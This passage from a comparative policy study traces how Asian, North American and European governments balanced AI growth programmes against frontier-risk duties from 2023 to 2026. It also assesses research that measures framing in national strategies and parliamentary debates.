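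Japan is a narrow case of layering, because the institute's new task of evaluating frontier models for security threats does not depend on the bill. There is also evidence for persistence. The bill had not reached parliament by late November, so Japanese law still placed no enforceable duty on frontier developers, and ministers were pushing deregulation at the same time. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reports a search for rules that hinder AI, with recommendations due around May 2027. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* that more than 16,000 laws and regulations are under review.

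Japan's changes of direction also fit poorly with path dependence. Its politicians considered hard law when Western governments did, then chose a softer law as the mood in the West changed. In 2026, the working group cited California and EU laws as reasons to add duties.

### South Korea: promotion and safety in one statute

South Korean legislators introduced the first bills for a general AI law in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. A few months earlier, in its national strategy of December 2019, the government had promised to allow new technology first and regulate it afterwards. A parliamentary subcommittee wrote that principle into a combined bill in February 2023, but legislators eventually removed it after civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected.

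The government's first response to generative AI was mainly industrial. In April 2023 the science ministry published a plan to make the country's very large AI models more competitive.

The National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act and passed it almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, in the middle of a crisis over the impeachment of President Yoon Suk Yeol. It took effect on 22 January 2026. Articles 13 to 26 support the industry through research, training data, help for small firms, AI clusters and data centres. Articles 27 to 36 deal with ethics and trust, and contain three main sets of duties:

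- **Transparency (Article 31):** companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated content.
- **Safety (Article 32):** developers of models above a compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks over the model's whole life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and report to the science ministry.
- **High-impact AI (Article 34):** companies must manage risks, explain results where they can, protect users and keep people in charge.

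"High-impact" covers systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields, such as health care, nuclear power, hiring and loans. It is similar to the EU's high-risk category, and both do little about general-purpose models that are dangerous whatever their intended use. Article 32 addresses those models, because it applies according to how much computation was used in training.

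The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as in Biden's order and ten times the EU's, and added other criteria that a model must meet. When the Act took effect, officials said that no model anywhere yet qualified. As developers use more computation, the duty could begin to apply to some models without any amendment.

Even for the companies that qualify, the maximum fine is ₩30 million, about $20,000, a tiny fraction of what the EU can impose. As in the Japanese outline, a company that neglects the safety duty is first ordered to correct the problem and is fined only if it disobeys. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine would matter little to a large American developer, though the ministry's power to order a suspension might matter more.

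South Korea's science ministry, which wrote the 2018 research strategy, both promotes the industry and enforces the law, much as Canada's industry department would have done. Bae Kyung-hoon, its minister since July 2025, previously ran the AI laboratory of the electronics group LG. The government asked parliament for about ₩10 trillion for AI in 2026, roughly three times the previous year's budget, aiming to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. The 2018 strategy had aimed for the top four by 2022.

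The broader strategy of 2019 also had social aims. *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article in ETHOS, the journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, lists among them people's happiness, quality of life and a response to changes in the job market. The Act's duty to manage the risks of very large models was new, since none of these aims called for it.

South Korea is a case of layering under the table of outcomes, because duties aimed at frontier risk now stand beside its growth programmes. It is a firmer case than Japan because those duties are already law. A sceptic could reasonably call it persistence in a better-drafted form, since no model yet meets the threshold, the fines are small and there is a year without enforcement. Nobody can judge how well the duties work until the ministry applies Article 32 to a real model.

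### China: strict about content, softer about everything else

China's first binding rules on AI predate ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021. Platforms that could influence public opinion had to register their algorithms, and users gained the right to switch recommendations off. The rules also protected delivery workers from algorithms that set impossible schedules. The regulator's rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and generated text, are dated 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They require labels on synthetic content that could mislead people, and consent from anyone whose face or voice a user edits.

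So the regulator was extending an existing system when it published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. The changes between the draft and the final July text show which aims lost priority.

| | **Draft, April 2023** | **Final text, July 2023** |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Development and use of products for the public | The same, with an explicit exemption for research and systems not offered to the public |
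| **Accuracy** | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| **Training data** | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| **Forbidden output** | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model and report to the authorities, with no deadline |
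| **Fines** | Up to 100,000 yuan where no other law applies | No amount of its own |
| **Political content** | "Core socialist values"; no subversion of state power | The same |

No language model could have met the draft's standard of accuracy, because all of them sometimes produce false information. Regulators relaxed nearly every demand that would have held companies back but kept the political one. They also added support for domestic chips and shared computing power, and the state planning commission joined the agencies that signed the text. The result fits the Carnegie Endowment's account of Chinese policy just after ChatGPT's release, but it also shows that regulators put control over political speech ahead of growth where the two conflicted.

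Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most public chatbots, need a security assessment before launch. A technical standard from early 2024 lists 31 risks to assess, in five groups: violations of socialist values, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services. Developers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of sampled answers are acceptable. The list does not include the risk that a model helps with a biological weapon or escapes human control. The standard mentions those dangers separately, as long-term risks that developers should watch.

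Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, found the same emphasis by measuring which words occur near each other in Chinese, American and EU policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, the word most closely associated with *anquan* (safety or security) was "stability", at 0.242 on a scale where 1 means that two words always occur together. "Testing" was almost level at 0.226, so the result is not clear-cut. The most influential terms in the Chinese texts included "generated content" and "labelling". In the EU texts, "safety" was associated with "health".

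Frontier risk is more prominent in China's non-binding texts than in its binding rules. In September 2024 a national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework. It listed the risks that AI could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that future systems might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 revision went further on loss of control and recommended ways to shut a system down in an emergency. It also discussed the misuse of open-source models, a sensitive subject in China because its companies release so many.

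The growth programme was moving much faster. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, consumption and government. It aimed for more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan measured success by how widely people use AI, rather than by the size of the AI industry as the 2017 plan had.

China's State Council put a general AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025. In October 2025, legislators instead amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article supports research and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. This was about as close as China came to meeting the 2017 plan's goal of "first AI laws" by 2025. The regulator also continued to issue rules on particular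 problems, including one that made labels on AI-generated content compulsory from September 2025.

China added strict content rules to its growth programme, but its economic framing persisted on frontier risk, because the binding duties were aimed at other harms. A serious argument against this verdict is that Chinese officials can already hold up a chatbot until it passes an assessment, a power that British and American testers do not have. To cover cyberattacks or weapons, they would mainly need new test questions, not a new institution. However, the assessment requirement applies only to services for the public, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally without any assessment.

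### India: permission required for two weeks

In April 2023, India's IT ministry told parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI.

On 1 March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Taken literally, this was stricter than Biden's order, which never required approval for a release. The advisory came weeks before a general election, soon after Google's Gemini chatbot had angered ministers with an answer about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it had little to do with severe harm. It also told platforms not to let AI threaten the integrity of elections.

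Entrepreneurs protested, and lawyers questioned whether an advisory could create such a duty. A minister quickly explained that the advisory did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but kept the request to label unreliable models and synthetic content.

Between the two versions, on 7 March, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The largest share was for computing, and the rest included money for Indian models, data sets, training and start-ups. NITI Aayog's 2018 paper had proposed research centres and shared data without any budget. The mission funded that kind of programme, and government-subsidised processors for researchers and small firms put "AI for All" partly into practice. The economic framing had lasted, and the government was now spending more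 on it.

In November 2025 India's IT ministry published guidelines for governing AI. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", and the ministry concluded that existing laws were enough for now. It listed loss of control as a risk, along with malicious use and threats to national security, and proposed a database of AI incidents with voluntary reporting.

India was more willing to regulate deepfakes. In February 2026 the ministry changed its binding rules for internet platforms, which must now label synthetic content and, in many cases, remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. Model developers have no comparable duty to test their models for dangerous abilities.

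The new rules took effect on 20 February, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. The hosts organised it around development, access and inclusion. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, including the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. Leading AI companies made "frontier" commitments, but these concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, whereas companies at the Seoul summit had promised to withhold models that were too dangerous. Indian companies announced very large investments in data centres.

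Of the five countries, India most clearly kept its economic framing. The best counterexample is the advisory of 1 March, when ministers were briefly willing to make companies wait for permission. They wanted this power to control political embarrassment and unreliable answers, and they gave it up within two weeks. Still, a pro-growth government can restrict a model, as India's did as soon as a model's output offended it.

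### Singapore: tests without duties

Singapore replaced its 2019 strategy on 4 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The first strategy had picked five national projects, including freight planning, border clearance and the prediction of chronic disease. As ETHOS notes, the second treats AI as something to use in every sector. It has three "systems", ten "enablers" and fifteen actions. The government also wanted to raise the number of AI specialists to 15,000. The new strategy changed the instruments and ambition but kept much the same aim of social and economic benefit.

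Singapore's approach to risk predated ChatGPT. In May 2022, building on its voluntary framework of 2019, the government launched AI Verify, software that companies use to check their own AI systems. A company runs technical tests for qualities such as fairness and robustness, answers questions about its procedures, and receives a report that it can show to customers, though there is no pass mark. The first version could not test large language models, so in 2024 the government added a second tool, Project Moonshot, which runs standard tests on a model and helps people look for prompts that make the model misbehave.

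These tools are useful to a bank choosing a chatbot. They are much less useful when a developer finds something alarming and would prefer not to publish it, because nobody has to run the tests or report the results. A governance framework for generative AI, also from 2024, covers incident reporting and security but is also voluntary. Like India, Singapore made an exception for politics, with an October 2024 law that bans deepfakes of candidates during elections.

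*Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026), a study for the Dutch foreign ministry, credits Singapore with a strong emphasis on safety, standards and guidelines. That description is fair. Singapore brought together researchers from America, China and elsewhere, and in May 2025 it published an agreed list of research priorities for AI safety, which included keeping control of very capable systems.

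This work makes Singapore the hardest of the five to classify, and a reader who gives it more weight could call the result layering. Persistence seems the better label, because the state's main tools serve companies that want to show that their products are trustworthy, and none of them places obligations on frontier developers. Singapore's government might reply that a city-state cannot impose rules on American laboratories. South Korea and Japan have much larger markets, but South Korea's law and Japan's outline rest on the assumption that a country can regulate models it did not build.

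## 2026: New plans and government access to the most capable models

By the spring of 2026 the most capable models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks largely on their own, which made the growth plans of 2025 harder to maintain. On 2 June President Trump, who had revoked Biden's reporting requirement in 2025, signed an order that lets federal agencies examine such models before release. Two days later Canada published a strategy that set dated targets for growth but none for safety. At the end of the year British ministers were arguing against a law that would guarantee government testers access to models.

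### Executive Order 14409

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump wrote that America leads in AI partly because “we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation”. He added that advanced models also bring “new national security considerations”. The news site TechTarget expected the order to cover models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own.

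Much of the order is about defence. For example, section 2 tells the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the repairs. Section 3 deals with the models themselves, in four steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building passes that threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
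3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next and can use it to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Partners presumably get access first so that a bank or an electricity company can find the holes in its own network before criminals have the same tool. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft that the White House rejected in May allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

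| | **Biden's Order 14110 (2023)** | **Trump's Order 14409 (2026)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above a public compute threshold | Above a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| **What developers provide** | Training plans, security measures and the results of their own tests | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| **Legal force** | Binding | Voluntary |
| **Severe harms named** | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
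| **Who decides what is covered** | The Commerce Department | The director of the NSA |
| **Approval before release** | Not required | Not required; section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a licence |

Biden's officials could require companies to submit paperwork, but they had to rely on the companies' own test results unless a company had separately agreed to give the American safety institute access. Under Trump's order, officials can test a model themselves, but only if the developer agrees. A company with something to hide would probably prefer Trump's order because it can decline to take part, while a company that cooperates gives up more than Biden's order required.

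The narrower list of harms is also a loss, because a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall below the NSA's threshold.

### How voluntary is it?

The administration finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. A White House official told Axios that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, companies limit their own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

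Companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Critics with different politics doubt they had much choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the framework could prove “far more arbitrary and burdensome” than Biden's approach.

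They have some evidence. The federal government is a large customer, so a developer that refuses a review may worry about its next contract. Earlier in the year the administration had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026), so companies knew it was prepared to punish one of them. When the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from the British testers, both complied, though no law required it.

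This kind of pressure works only on companies that want something from Washington. A source told Axios that the framework depends on developers seeking the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The framework also exempts open models, including American ones. If open models stay only a few months behind closed ones, the government will inspect the first model with a dangerous ability, but an open model will reach the same ability a few months later without being inspected.

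The framework was still secret in mid-October. One question outsiders could not answer was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). By then the White House had issued another executive order, on "super intelligence", and reached an accord with the industry. At their launch on 29 September, Vice President Vance again favored working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

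The Action Plan of July 2025 had already asked the American institute to test frontier models for national-security risks. Two accounts therefore somewhat overstate how much the executive order changed. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, makes it sound like a reversal, and the law firm Paul Weiss describes the preceding year as “totally hands-off”. The new elements are the timing, before release, and the NSA's authority. The Commerce Department, which houses the institute, is only consulted under section 3.

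Safety therefore returned to US policy as a national security concern. This is layering, since the government added a review process without cutting its growth programmes. The arrangement is fragile, however, because a president created it by executive action and developers can decline to take part.

### California, New York and the fight over federal override

The binding American duties on frontier developers come from the states. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in September 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident causes more than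 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report such risks, and fines can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state examines models before release, so both depend on what developers disclose. But a company that breaks its own published safety plan in California now risks a fine, which it did not for breaking the promises made at Seoul.

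Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to override such laws since 2025. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and commissioned a proposal for Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. NYU Stern's *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* points out that five of the proposal's seven parts ask for new federal action on matters such as child safety and fraud, and that states would keep their powers over child protection and consumer fraud. The proposal's main deregulatory aim is to stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, the subject of the California and New York laws.

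In a House draft of 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for mandatory audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The audits would have gone further than anything in California's law, so whether overriding state laws reduces safety depends on what Congress replaces them with.

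By early December Congress had not overridden the state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested every federal attempt to override them since December 2025, argues that no president or agency can erase a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

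### Canada: nine years after the first strategy

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched Canada's new AI strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. India had used the same slogan in 2018. Canada is the best case for a before-and-after comparison because it had the earliest national AI strategy and the same institutes are still at work.

| | **2017** | **2026** |
|---|---|---|
| **Main worry** | Researchers leaving for American firms | Slow adoption, start-ups moving abroad, reliance on foreign computing |
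| **Aim** | A stronger position in AI research and training | Productivity, jobs, adoption and sovereignty |
| **Money** | C$125 million | More than C$2 billion, some of it announced earlier |
| **Research** | Chairs and three centres | Nearly 200 chairs, up from 130, and C$130 million to help the same three institutes commercialise their work |
| **Risk** | Research on ethical and legal questions | Privacy and online-safety laws, C$50 million for the safety institute |
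| **In charge** | CIFAR, with finance ministry money | A minister for AI |

The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) sets a target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, up from 12%. The government hopes that adoption will create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, and expects to support a 3% rise in GDP, worth nearly C$200 billion (page 11). It promises a public supercomputer and another C$700 million to give smaller companies affordable access to computing, on top of more than C$2 billion in existing investments. Partnerships that it was still finalising could add 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030 (pages 33–34 and 41). The government may also take shares in promising AI companies through a new C$500 million fund.

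Sovereignty is the newest of these aims. Canadian officials now worry that a foreign government could restrict access to the computers that Canadian companies and ministries rely on. In February, Canada and Germany started a Sovereign Technology Alliance to share models and infrastructure and agree on standards for evaluating AI (page 46).

The strategy puts safety first in its chapter order, but treats it as a means to adoption, as the House of Lords report of 2018 did: “Trust is not a brake on innovation” (page 14). The strategy cites a finding that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, but doesn't discuss whether they might be right. The finding appears in a passage on why Canadians use AI so little, and ministers treat low trust and poor knowledge of AI as the obstacles to remove (page 10).

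Most of the promised protections are for consumers: privacy, children's safety online, tools against deepfakes, safer chatbots and a certificate for trustworthy AI products. On frontier risk, ministers promise to work with leading AI companies against cyber and national-security threats, and to spend C$50 million on expanding the safety institute (page 16). That is one-fourteenth as much as the new money for smaller companies' computing. Ministers do not say over how many years they will spend the C$50 million, or whether it is in addition to the C$50 million from 2024. The strategy contains no successor to the failed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and no duties for frontier developers.

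The Canadian Press called the strategy "light on timelines and details" in CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) pointed out that it mixed new measures with old announcements. The criticism about timelines and details is most justified on safety. The strategy sets dates for its adoption and jobs targets but not for any of the safety measures on pages 14 to 16, so the government has no deadline to meet for its online-safety law.

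Canada kept its economic framing, but the focus moved from research to adoption and control of infrastructure. Safety returned mainly as consumer protection. The strategy would enlarge Canada's AI safety institute, which offers limited protection against frontier risk, but Canadian law still places no obligations on the companies the institute studies.

### Britain: an agreement first, a law later

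By December 2026 Labour had still not introduced its promised bill on frontier models, and the closest thing to one was the October clause on inspecting AI companies. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government unable to agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should address.

Ministers acknowledged the danger. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called frontier AI “a question of national security” and of democratic power (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, said that testing before release should become the norm. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told Parliament that AI had reached a tipping point. Days later, his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin,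 2026) reports these statements, as well as officials' fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

The British government wants an international agreement on AI regulation first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants an international convention, but it wants Britain to pursue one together with four other measures, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, argues that Parliament can set terms for any AI sold in Britain.

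Reynolds said that no single country could pass such a law. But California alone has regulated the same developers since January, though most of them are based there and cannot easily leave. The stronger objection to waiting for a G20 agreement is that it needs both the United States and China, and the White House has spent two years resisting foreign rules on American technology.

In Britain, then, safety returned as national security, in speeches and in the institute's budget. In law it has hardly returned at all.

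### France and Germany

A French or German bill on frontier AI would add little, because the EU's AI Act already covers general-purpose models. The two governments influence frontier safety mainly through their votes in the EU.

France's and Germany's own plans are about growth. In July 2025, French ministers launched the *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI") programme, which aims for all large companies and 80% of small and medium-sized ones to use AI by 2030. Germany's High-Tech Agenda, from the same month, aims for AI to generate a tenth of economic output by 2030. Both targets resemble Canada's, and both shift attention from producing AI research, the main focus of the 2018 strategies, to using AI.

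In France, frontier risk is at least a small part of national security work, through the safety institute. Germany is working on shared evaluation standards as part of its alliance with Canada, but the alliance exists mainly to reduce dependence on American and Chinese suppliers. Both countries kept the economic framing at national level, and the law on frontier risk came from the EU.

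## What studies of policy texts and debates measure

Studies of what governments and parliaments write and say about AI seem to contradict each other. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that parliamentary talk about AI rose steeply after ChatGPT's release, mainly because politicians talked more about ethics and regulation. According to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the German research institute CAIS of an article by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, the European Parliament told much the same stories about AI from 2020 to 2024, and ChatGPT made little difference. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Chirita and Chirita, 2026) reports that economic opportunity is losing weight in the national strategies of EU members while risk and compliance gain. But *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg,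 2026) found that when politicians propose a response to AI's effects on work, they mostly propose more AI.

| | **Material** | **Period** | **What they measured** | **Result** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suter and colleagues | Speeches in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland | 2014–2024 | How much legislators discuss AI, and which issues they raise | Steep rise after ChatGPT, led by ethics and regulation |
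| Goldmann and Plümer, via CAIS | European Parliament documents | 2020–2024 | The kinds of story told about AI | Hardly any change |
| Chirita and Chirita | National strategies of EU members | Not stated | The weight of each topic in the text | Economic opportunity down, risk and compliance up |
| Chueri and Törnberg | 1,514,950 speeches in 33 parliaments | 2023–2026 | Proposed responses to AI's effects on work | Promotion 55.2%, regulation 21.8% |
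| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national strategies | 2017–2025 | Whether a theme appears at all | Leadership in 59, ethical use in 68 |

### Present or absent

Faveri and Bhasin conducted the largest hand-coded study of the strategies themselves. They read each strategy once to list themes and again to look for them, and copied out the passage that supported each decision. They then scored each theme 1 if it was present and 0 if it was not.

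| **Theme** | **Strategies, of 74** | **Share** |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights, as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security, as a goal | 15 | 20% |

These figures are good evidence that the competitiveness frame spread far beyond the first wave and that ethics became an expected topic in a strategy.

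Codes that record only whether a theme is present can't show a change of emphasis. Suppose a government publishes a strategy in 2018 with fifty pages on growth and one on safety, and another in 2025 with twenty-five pages on each. Both strategies get a 1 for both themes, so the coding shows no change. If most strategies already mention a theme, the share that mention it can't rise much, and a document's score for the theme falls only if the document omits it entirely.

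The strategies are also unevenly spread over time. Of the 74, 26 are from 2017–2019 and 23 from 2023–2025, but the yearly numbers vary from 3 to 18. Faveri and Bhasin plot raw counts for each year, so a theme that appeared in every strategy would drop from 18 in 2019 to 5 in 2022. They acknowledge this, and they sensibly avoid yearly percentages because a year with three strategies could easily show 0% or 100%. But this leaves their claim that convergence sped up after 2020 without much support.

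Grouping the years would help only partly, because different countries published in different periods. Many of the later strategies came from countries such as Jamaica, Zambia and Bangladesh, which had no strategy in the first wave. If human rights were more common after 2022, the newcomers might account for the increase even if no first-wave government had changed its mind. Updated strategies also count separately, so a government that often revises its strategy has more influence on the totals.

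Faveri and Bhasin's coding is too coarse to measure attention to frontier risk. The list of themes includes "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks", but nothing specifically about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Britain's 2021 sentence on non-aligned general AI would be coded the same way as a promise that public-sector chatbots will be reliable. Faveri and Bhasin suggest adding AI safety frameworks to the list in future.

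The low figure for national security needs similar care. The same study points out that governments may cover the subject in separate documents, as Canada did in its defence industrial strategy of February 2026, and the study's definition of a national AI strategy excludes plans for a single sector. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, found national security in 45% of their sample, more than twice the earlier figure. But they studied about 20 mostly rich or large countries, including the United States and China, and read action plans and budget documents along with the strategies. How often security appears therefore depends a good deal on which countries and documents a study includes.

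### Measuring emphasis

A better measure is how extensively a document covers a theme. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that scored more than 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents from 1 to 3 on how extensively they cover each of 24 kinds of risk. Good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description, so a passing mention of cyberattacks is not enough.

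Azin and Zandhessami also scored how deeply each strategy treated a goal, based on how prominent the goal was, how specific the measures were and whether they had resources. Economic competitiveness appeared in 95% of the strategies and ethical AI in 85%, but many governments wrote about ethics in much less detail. CIFAR's surveys had found the same imbalance for inclusion in the first wave of strategies.

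Their account of change over time is much less reliable. They describe the strategies of 2021–2025 as more balanced between economic and other goals than earlier ones. But only three of the 20 strategies they list date from 2021, and none is newer than Britain's, from September of that year. Any shift they found therefore rests on three countries and happened before ChatGPT.

Chirita and Chirita used structural topic modelling, which could in principle show whether the economic framing lasted. A computer finds groups of words that tend to occur together, treats each group as a topic, and estimates each topic's share of each document. Researchers can then check whether the shares vary with the date. Because the shares in a document add up to 100%, one topic can gain only if another loses. Coding for presence misses such shifts because it records only whether a topic appears.

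But the article, which is mostly about a model of how AI affects workers, does not list the strategies, give the years they cover or report the topic shares. Readers therefore cannot tell whether economic opportunity fell from, say, 50% of the text to 45% or to 15%. The finding is plausible, since EU governments writing after 2021 knew they would have to apply the AI Act and had reason to write about compliance. In that case, though, the text would reflect an EU legal duty as much as any new national priority. French and German ministers were still setting ambitious growth targets in 2025.

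Zhumadilov is measuring how much each strategy emphasizes each of several frames. Language models extract the frames, and people check the results. The documents run from 2017 to 2026, so this could become the best test of whether the balance among frames has changed, but the preliminary results compare countries rather than years. Most strategies combine several frames with none clearly dominant, and the most common pattern is an emphasis on building capacity. Ulnicane had found a similar mixture in European and American documents from before 2019.

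### More speeches, the same stories

The sharpest contradiction is between the studies of the European Parliament by Suter and colleagues and by Goldmann and Plümer. One study found a surge and the other found stability, but they examined different things.

The number of speeches on a topic can rise while the topic's share of the debate falls. For example, a parliament might hear ten speeches on AI in 2021, five about growth and five about regulation, and a hundred in 2023, forty about growth and sixty about regulation. Regulation accounts for most of the increase, and growth's share falls from 50% to 40%, but members make eight times as many speeches about growth as before. Someone who reported only one of these three results would be accurate, but would give a different account of the debate depending on which one they chose.

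Goldmann and Plümer studied narrative plots and found confidence that politicians can govern AI, calls for coordinated regulation, and many heroes and beneficiaries. Goldmann explains the approach in a companion paper, *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, which covers 18 documents from the European Parliament from 2020 to 2024 and 25 from the Bundestag, the German parliament, from 2018 to 2024. About 1,400 narratives were coded by hand. The most common type in both parliaments was the "story of control", in which policy can manage a problem. The second most common was stories of improvement in the European Parliament and stories of decline in the Bundestag.

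A story of control can stay the same while its subject changes. In 2020 a member might have argued that Europe could control biased hiring software with a good law, and in 2023 that it could control the most powerful models the same way. Both are stories of control, but the second supports duties on frontier developers that hardly anyone was proposing in 2020. The stability that Goldmann and Plümer found is therefore compatible with a large change in what the Parliament wanted to regulate.

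By 2020 the Parliament was asking for a law on ethical principles, so ChatGPT gave its members a new reason to use a narrative they already favored. Because the studies begin in 2020, they also cannot show whether the framing of 2017–2019 had lasted until then. If the main study uses the same 18 documents as the companion paper, it has fewer than four a year, which would make a moderate shift hard to detect.

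Suter and colleagues cover the longer period, with eight years of speeches before ChatGPT. They combined automated text analysis with close reading, and found that the four legislatures reacted at the same time but kept distinct interests. American legislators stressed defence, Singapore's linked AI to innovation and the workforce, and the European Parliament concentrated on ethical governance. Swiss members spoke about AI less, mostly in connection with regulation. ChatGPT thus seems to have increased discussion of AI in all four legislatures without making their debates alike. This is some evidence against a strong version of the reset, in which one shock pushed every country towards the same new concerns.

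### Who is speaking, and about what

Chueri and Törnberg seem to contradict Suter and colleagues on regulation. They found speeches about AI and work in the 33 parliaments, used a language model to sort the responses the speeches proposed, and validated the model's coding. Enablement and investment made up 55.2% of mentions of responses, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation for people who lose out 2.3%.

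Their data begin in 2023, so they have no earlier baseline for measuring what ChatGPT changed. But the contradiction remains. If ethics and regulation accounted for most of a steep rise up to 2024, one would expect them to be prominent in the debate afterwards too.

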